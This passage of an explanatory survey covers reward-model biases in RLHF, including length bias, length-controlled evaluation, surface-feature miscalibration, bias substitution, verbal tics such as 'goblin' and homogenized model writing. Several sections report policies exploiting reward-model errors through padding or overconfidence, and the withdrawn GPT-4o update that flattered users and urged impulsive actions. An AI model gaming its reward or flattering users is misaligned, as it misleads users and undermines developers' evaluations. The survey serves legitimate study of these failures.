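In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment to see how much additional data would help, using a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters) and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is strictly proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 41%. A formula with log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion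 to M fitted badly. Their theory also implies that a policy's KL divergence from the starting model shouldn't exceed about log M, because beyond that point the policy is mostly exploiting the proxy's errors.

All the curves from gold models use one reward model's score in place of true quality, so they measure only how far a small reward model departs from a large one. If the gold model overrates padding, a policy that learns to pad will appear to improve.

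## Why do reward models favour padding, and what happens when that is corrected?

Developers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, and most treated this as a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three kinds of preference data: people's choices between long answers to general questions, upvotes on answers to technical questions, and artificial dialogues in which a model had been told to write one good and one bad reply. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones, and from 59 to 94 in the dialogues.

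Reward scores went up too. To see how much of the rise would remain at constant length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands made up only 2% of the total gain on the general questions, 27% in the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions, where answers were already near the maximum length and could hardly grow. The 2% figure is unreliable because few answers to general questions were still as short as before training. It rose to 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths before and after training closer together.

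Next, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length. The reward was 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L is a target such as 156 tokens, so an answer of exactly L tokens earned the most, whatever its content. AI judges then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

| Preference data | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight untrained answers |
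|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogues | 63% | 64% | 52% |

By this measure, rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have liked long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the general questions and in the dialogues, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on length did, yet won far less often. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged the policy from reaching the target by repeating itself, so it had to add description instead. Consistent with this, the length-only reward did worse on those two datasets without the penalty. The models, reward models and judges all date from 2023 or earlier,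 so the result doesn't show that RLHF mostly adds length today.

Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. On the general questions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, but it predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing may also have removed useful pairs, but a fall that large suggests the reward model had learned little besides length. Penalising length during training didn't solve the problem either, and on two of the three datasets the policy failed to raise its reward at all.

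Reward models learn to use length easily because almost every pair of answers differs in length, and comparing lengths requires no knowledge of the subject. To predict whether an answer about a lease is useful, a model has to relate the answer to the request and to facts about leases. Length can also be a sign of a good answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Hu and colleagues, which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the preference for longer answers is partly right, which makes it hard to remove without losing something useful.

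### Correcting the measurement

AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer who relies on one may mistake padding for improvement. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% when tested as the model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised that score to 64.3% by asking the model for as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9% by asking it to be concise.

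Their correction starts by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(m + φ × tanh(d) + i)

Here σ is the logistic function, m is the model's general strength compared with the baseline, and i adjusts for how hard the particular request is. The length difference d is in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model depend on it. The function tanh flattens out, so an answer already much longer than the baseline's gains little from extra length. After fitting the formula, the researchers set d to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 41.9% and the detailed one 51.6%.

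A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting off answers to requests that the model handles badly. Without a safeguard, the formula would attribute those losses to the answers' short length and discount them. A mild penalty on large values of φ is meant to prevent this by making the formula attribute losses to the model's strength first.

The correction changed the rankings considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Openly available models trained with RLHF fell the most, perhaps because their developers had tuned them to do well on AlpacaEval. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is modest support for the correction, because the comparison covers only 38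 models, the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the visitors may also favour long answers. In August 2024 the site, now called LMArena, introduced its own correction, known as style control, which covers formatting as well as length.

Both corrections estimate what would happen if answers didn't differ in length, but neither measures whether a particular answer needed its length. If an extra paragraph contains a step the user would otherwise have missed, a correction may remove part of the credit for that step along with the credit for padding. Borisov and colleagues avoid this problem by using only requests for which a short answer is enough. Their 304 requests include the capital of Australia, one-line computer commands and messages that say only "ok". They wrote the shortest sufficient reply to each and counted how many more characters a model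 used. The typical excess varied about tenfold across 76 models, so by January 2026 some models padded heavily and others did not. However, the count treats every extra character as waste, even in an explanation that some users would welcome.

### Changing one feature at a time

In ordinary preference data, longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to isolate five surface features: length, list format, jargon, flattery and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase one feature, then rewrite the result to reduce it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, because rewriting leaves its own traces, such as smoother phrasing. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs,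 along with choices from four reward models and three AI judges.

They report skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the choice of most of the three people. A model can match people on skew and still have high miscalibration. Suppose people prefer the jargon version in 20 pairs out of 100, and a reward model prefers it in 20 others. Both have a skew of 20%, but they disagree on 40 pairs, so the model's miscalibration is 40%.

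On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, and in over half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models agreed with people about jargon no more often than they would have by chance.

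The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose them about as often, and the models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of pairs. A preference for lists therefore isn't simply an error. When one version was flattering, AI judges picked it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs and people picked it in about half, while the reward models picked it slightly less often than people did.

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise, and they knew what the study was about. The rewriting also sometimes changed more than one feature. In a published example, the lengthened answer about exercise includes new information, with a target of 30 minutes a day and a remark about the stress hormone cortisol.

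All four reward models had trained on the same public collection of preferences, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in 2,500 pairs sampled from it. When only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. Oddly, people in the experiment mostly rejected jargon. This is probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, whereas the experiment's rewriting added only the jargon. If so, a reward model trained on ordinary answers will give some reward to technical phrases even when there is no expertise behind them.

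The researchers tried to repair the reward models with counterexamples. They found training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer, and added the new pair to the training data with the same winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, plus some ordinary pairs in two cases, reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed. The change in miscalibration, in percentage points, varied widely between features.

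| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| List format | −10.0 | +4.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. After the repair, the reward models chose longer versions less often, but the match between their choices and people's improved by only 3.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. The small increases for flattery and lists are also too uncertain to count as real harm. Still, the method makes overcorrection likely, because the new pairs show the feature being corrected only in losing answers. A reward model can learn from them that lists are bad without learning when a list helps.

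### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind in a released product was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

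OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The account is still plausible, because people who rate an answer have usually just read it and haven't yet found out whether the advice was any good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

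Automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI relied on the good results and released it. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers had apparently noticed a real fault that they couldn't yet describe precisely, much as Polanyi's account would predict. OpenAI has since said that such judgements can block a release even when the measurements look good.

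### Reward models that penalise length

By 2026, several developers had selected their preference data to stop reward models from favouring longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that this had overcorrected the bias on some tasks. They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Four were recent and among the leaders on a standard benchmark, and the fifth, built on the older language model DeBERTa, had no such protection against length bias. For each problem, the researchers took a wrong solution of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, and had a small language model expand the correct one to about 477. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct solution equally often at either length.

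The next table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the result for long solutions after a correction the researchers devised.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
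| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model did no better than chance until the correct solution was made longer, and then it seemed quite accurate. The four newer models got worse with the longer solutions, and AllenAI's reward model scored the wrong solution higher in about 44% of cases. Padding is a reason to score a correct solution below a concise one, but hardly a reason to score it below a wrong one. The small model that expanded the solutions may also have introduced confusing steps, which could explain part of the drop.

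The newer reward models penalise length only in some cases. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, their scores still tended to rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, though the longer answers may well have deserved higher scores. The same model can penalise padding in a mathematics solution and still give higher scores to longer answers elsewhere, so developers did not overcorrect for length uniformly across tasks.

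The correction works on the long list of numbers, h, that a reward model's last layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over long correct solutions, averaged them again over short correct ones, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction, p, that roughly stands for verbosity. They then removed whatever part of h lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

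If h were (3, 4) and the direction p were (1, 0), removing p from h would leave (0, 4). Suppose the last layer computes the score as w · h, where w is a list of weights. Removing p then changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). Since w · p is positive if the reward model favours verbosity and negative if it penalises it, the same operation can remove a bonus in one model and a penalty in another. A plain length penalty can't do that, because someone first has to know whether the model favours or penalises verbosity.

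The correction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models and made no clear difference in the fourth. In the older model, it removed all of the apparent skill, which had come only from length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Such a small gain suggests that the correction is safe to use for this task, but not that it makes a reward model much better.

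The method also worked on hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and removing the direction for hedging almost eliminated this drop.

The correction failed on flattery, which the researchers tested in the narrow form of agreeing with a user's suggested answer. They took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement often lowered these rates, but it also made the models less likely to favour correct suggestions. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after it. When the model had originally been wrong and the user suggested the correct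 answer, it favoured that answer 57.0% of the time before the correction and only 16.8% after. On mathematics, the correction made AllenAI's model favour wrong suggestions more often. Agreement with the user and agreement with the facts apparently overlap inside these models, so removing the first can also affect the second.

The fifth fault Fein and colleagues describe is a preference for the style of particular language models. For each answer, they calculated how much more probable it was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with its reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but for some pairings of reward model and language model they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction could not correct this, because a model's style is entangled with content and varies from one request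 to the next. A policy may therefore earn a higher score just by writing in a style that resembles the reward model's training data.

### A shorter answer and a more confident one

A reward model usually has several faults at once, and training pushes the policy to exploit whichever ones still raise its reward. Lamparth and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote *One Bias After Another*, call it "reward bias substitution" when correcting one fault makes the policy exploit another.

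They demonstrated it by training a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the table above, and subtracting a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each setting of λ (0, 4 and 8). At 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for hedging. The results below compare the highest setting with no penalty.

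| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident, its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right, and it got many more trivia questions wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

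It is less clear how the penalty did so. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length pushed the policy towards sounding confident, because cutting hedges both saves tokens and raises the reward model's score. But stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen. Some of the lost accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as the policy dropping intermediate steps that had helped it reach the answer, in which case the penalty removed useful text as well as padding. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model. Larger models may save tokens in other ways, including through the dense prose that some recent ones write.

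Other surface features can be correlated with length in the same way. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had blamed the poster. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, presumably because telling someone they were wrong takes more explaining. A penalty on length could therefore reward siding with the user, although agreement with users did not clearly increase in the training experiment.

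Shorter answers aren't always less accurate. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data selection, describes training models to answer questions about images. At four billion parameters, a model trained on selected examples was 14.2 points more accurate than one trained on the unselected collection, and it used less than half as much computation per correct answer. Training a model on good short answers may be safer than pushing a finished model to be brief, because the examples show what to leave out. But the tests had checkable answers, so they don't show whether the same approach would improve an essay.

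### Testing a correction on the policy's own answers

Developers commonly test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking whether its scores still follow length and whether it still picks the better answer in each pair. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such tests can't distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved, because the answers that matter are the ones a policy will go on to write.

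Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for length and 0.5 points for a confident tone, and a developer removes the point for length. One policy starts out writing equal numbers of long careful answers and short careful ones. Training would have pushed it towards the long ones before the correction, but now both kinds score 0, so training no longer encourages padding. A second policy starts out writing equal numbers of long careful answers and short confident guesses. The correction lowers the score of the careful answers from 1 to 0, while the guesses still score 0.5. With a β of 0.1, training would now lead to about 148 guesses for each careful answer. A test on a fixed collection of answers would give the corrected reward model the same result in both cases, because the test doesn't involve either policy.

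The researchers prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction has four different outcomes, even though every measurement on the fixed data is identical. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of each answer. Passing a fixed test therefore can't guarantee that a correction will work, but such tests are still useful. In the example, a test that revealed the half point for confidence would have warned the developer.

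Real corrections can fail in this way. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. Across a whole collection of requests, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers compete only with other answers to the same request, and among those, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter ones. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than the original one had been. When one of the reward models then picked solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

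They recommend testing the corrected reward model by using it. A developer trains a policy briefly with the original reward model and again with the corrected one, or uses each to select the best of many answers. The developer then measures whether quality changed and whether other surface features shifted, including at least length, confidence and flattery.

| Quality of the policy's answers | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature shifts |
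|---|---|---|
| Rises | Bias removed | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Bias moved |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias moved, with harm |

The developer should repeat the test with a second, unrelated starting policy, because the outcome can depend on what the first one tended to write. Reporting how much the correction shrank or stretched the scores also helps, since a change in scale alone can alter how strongly the scores influence the policy during training.

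A survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the method from *One Bias After Another*, which lowered quality with one of five reward models. Twelve others improved the policy's answers, but nobody had checked the full range of side effects. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured how the quality of a policy's answers changed.

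The recommended test has limits too, since it can rule out a shift only in the features that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI tested the policy's own answers when it tried its GPT-4o update on real users, but it didn't measure flattery. The test also needs a trustworthy measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues could use trivia questions, which have right answers. A eulogy has no right answer, so a developer would need people or an AI judge to decide whether the corrected policy writes better ones, and those judges may share the reward model's bias toward length or flattery.

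## Why does the writing of language models sound alike?

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to a single reward, making this an unusually well-documented case of training causing a verbal tic.

OpenAI discovered its model's habit of mentioning goblins partly by luck. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to check for the word when they investigated the complaints. The increase in goblin mentions didn't seem alarming at first, but it grew with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality instructed to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses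 but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI also compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without creature words. One reward signal the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how large the advantage was, but a small one could be enough. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin before training, and the mention adds 0.5 to the score. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(5), or about 148, so roughly one answer in 70 mentions one.

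OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instruction, yet mentions of goblins also increased without it, by nearly the same proportion. The company describes a loop that can spread such a habit. Playful answers score higher, and some of them mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples in later training, and the next model learns the habit from them. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

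OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy mode and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit no longer depended on the personality. How much the reuse of answers contributed is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the goblin examples.

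### A preference for the familiar

Goblins are rare in ordinary prose, but the reward made them common. Much of the sameness in AI writing, however, comes from overusing what was already common. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to "typicality bias", a tendency among raters to prefer familiar text. They cite psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to think statements are truer when they are easy to read.

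Their model splits an answer's reward into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here u(y) is how useful the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. As before, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, which serves here as a measure of how typical it is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

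The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. Suppose the starting model tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 15 to 1, and the model then tells the first joke 94% of the time.

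The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had equal ratings for correctness, and found that the more probable answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model (a model that has only learned to continue text) and 0.65 with another.

Raters seem to prefer typical text, but the reason is uncertain. When two answers are equally correct, the better-organised one may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of what the researchers call bias could be good judgement.

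The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average and each joke is 50 tokens long, γ is only about 1.1, and the first joke's share rises from 60% to 61%. The effect would be larger for texts that differ more in probability. If one joke's tokens had log-probabilities 0.2 higher on average, training would triple its odds. Training would still push models towards typical text, but much less than the first calculation suggests.

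### Where the variety disappears

If raters' preferences were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear when a developer starts training on preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They had each copy answer every request 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

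| Version of Olmo 3 | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Training on checkable answers | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Both versions that learned from examples lost most of their diversity during that stage, before any training on preferences. Think lost more, probably because only two other models had written its examples, whereas Instruct's came from more sources. Zhang and colleagues' figures for another open model, Tulu 3, show the same pattern. Its diversity score for continuing poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after training on examples, then to 10.8% after training on preferences.

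Raters may still be partly responsible, because most of the models that wrote the examples had gone through preference training. A new model can pick up raters' taste from these examples without being trained on ratings, just as GPT-5.5 apparently picked up the habit of mentioning goblins.

Training can improve individual stories while making a collection of them more repetitive, which is why a developer might accept the loss of variety. By one measure, 16 stories by the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, compared with fewer than three for Think or Instruct. But an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, though the base model was easy to beat because nobody had trained it to follow requests. The wording of Think's stories became more varied as their meanings converged, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed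 the change.

### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The most typical reply is then a varied set of jokes rather than the single most typical joke.

In one example, the request was for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, the model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

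People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the improvement in jokes, but the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. On simple questions with many possible answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

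Verbalized sampling also shows that training hasn't erased all of the variety. With this method, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity on poems after preference training, compared with about a quarter when asked directly. A user can recover some of the lost variety by asking for several versions, but most people who want a eulogy won't think to do that.

### Different models, the same metaphor

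In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that different models tend to give similar answers, so switching models adds less variety than users might hope. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent a text's meaning. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

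When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Between different models, the average similarity was still 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, though one company makes both. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies, but their descriptions of an iPhone case shared several phrases.

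Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that developers may use similar data or train on text from one another's models. Typicality bias could also contribute, because models that start from much the same web text and then favour its most typical parts will produce similar writing. But people compared time to a river long before language models existed. Without the same number of answers from people for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the sameness comes from the models and how much from the request.

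Text length can also affect embedding similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, though the comments and their authors were the same. The rise was eight times as large as a change in political discussion that Liu had reported in an earlier study, which Liu and Shu now attribute to length. Length hardly affected a second embedding model, mpnet, which Karouzos and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues used an OpenAI model that wasn't in this test, but length probably doesn't explain most of their result, given the low scores for unrelated answers and the repeated phrases.

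Names can be counted without embeddings. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Elara was the most common name in stories by the Qwen and Gemma models tested, while Gemini Flash Lite favoured Elias Thorne. The most common four-word opening began about 3% to 4% of a typical model's stories and 22% of the most repetitive model's.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared 28 open models with published authors. Sui gave each model the beginning of a story, had it write the next sentence, and used the model's probabilities to measure the surprise of that sentence and of the author's. Surprise is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, so a less probable sentence is more surprising. The authors' sentences were two to four times as surprising as the models'.

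Some of this gap is built into the test, because a model picks its words using the same probabilities that the test uses to measure surprise. Sui therefore also used a measure that subtracts how probable each sentence would be without the story before it. The gap remained, which means the models' sentences were more predictable from the preceding story than the human authors' were. Among models trained to follow instructions, the gap was about a quarter wider for fiction than for news or essays.

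Training models to follow instructions usually widened the simple gap in surprise between the authors' writing and the models' own. The ratio between the two rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for the smallest Gemma model but hardly changed for Llama 3.1. The adjusted gap changed less consistently. On stories from The New Yorker, it widened in seven of eleven models and narrowed in three.

Surprise is only weakly linked to quality. Sui scored the texts with the reward model for writing built by Chakrabarty and colleagues, and the correlation between surprise and score averaged about 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores, so surprise is a poor guide to whether a particular passage is good. This makes sense, since random words would be more surprising than any story.

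### Fewer dashes, denser sentences

The most famous habits of AI writing have faded, and others have replaced them. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 human articles written before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models. He called a word, phrase or pattern a "tell" if a model used it at least twice as often as people did. Druck works for the marketing firm Graphite, which is a reason for some caution about the counts.

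GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. In a follow-up, Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5 but still had 2,548 tells, only 4% fewer. The totals are hard to interpret because any one person also uses some words at twice the average rate, and Graphite doesn't report how many tells a single human author would have.

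About 65% of the tells each appeared in only one family of models. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that models give similar answers, because two models can use the same metaphor but express it in different stock phrases.

In 2026 people began to complain that some models' prose had become hard to follow. They called the compressed English of coding agents "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that Claudish terms are ordinary in software engineering, but that Claude stands out for how often it uses them and how it packs them together. His tool for translating Claudish into plainer English had over a million views on X.

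In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions that earlier research had linked to slower or harder reading. The examples below come from the models they tested.

| Construction | Example | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may first take the word for a noun |
| A thing that acts like a living creature | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use what is alive to work out who did what |
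| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| A clause without "that" or "which" | "the job you hate" | No word marks where the clause begins |

They also measured how far apart related words stood in a sentence, and how often a model used pairs of words that never occurred in a large reference collection. They collected casual conversations, coding sessions and school essays from nine recent models, and conversations and essays from smaller ones.

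All nine recent models used more unusual word combinations than people did, and more sentences in which things act like living creatures. In conversation, most also used more stacked nouns and longer-distance connections between words. But the human conversations were film subtitles, and stacked nouns are rare in film dialogue, so some of that difference may come from the choice of comparison.

Clark and colleagues compared the models' sentences with paraphrases made by translating each sentence into Japanese and back, which tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer in the paraphrases, so the models had used them where a plainer version was available. Translation would probably simplify human prose too, but the older Llama models' text changed much less, so translation alone can't explain the larger changes in the recent models'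 text.

### Pressure to be brief

Clark and colleagues point to training on mathematics and code as the cause, since it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can understand the explanation. Limits on how much text a model can hold at once may also create pressure to use fewer tokens, although RLHF with human raters has usually led to longer answers.

One experiment tested whether pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar by training a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The training rewarded correct sentences and penalized length. Each event could be described in a longer or shorter way, for example with or without an optional "that". Without the KL penalty, the model chose the shorter version almost every time, whereas human writers vary their choice with the context. It also left out "that" in constructions it hadn't practised.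 The preference for shorter versions spread to only one of four unrelated kinds of construction, and only without the KL penalty.

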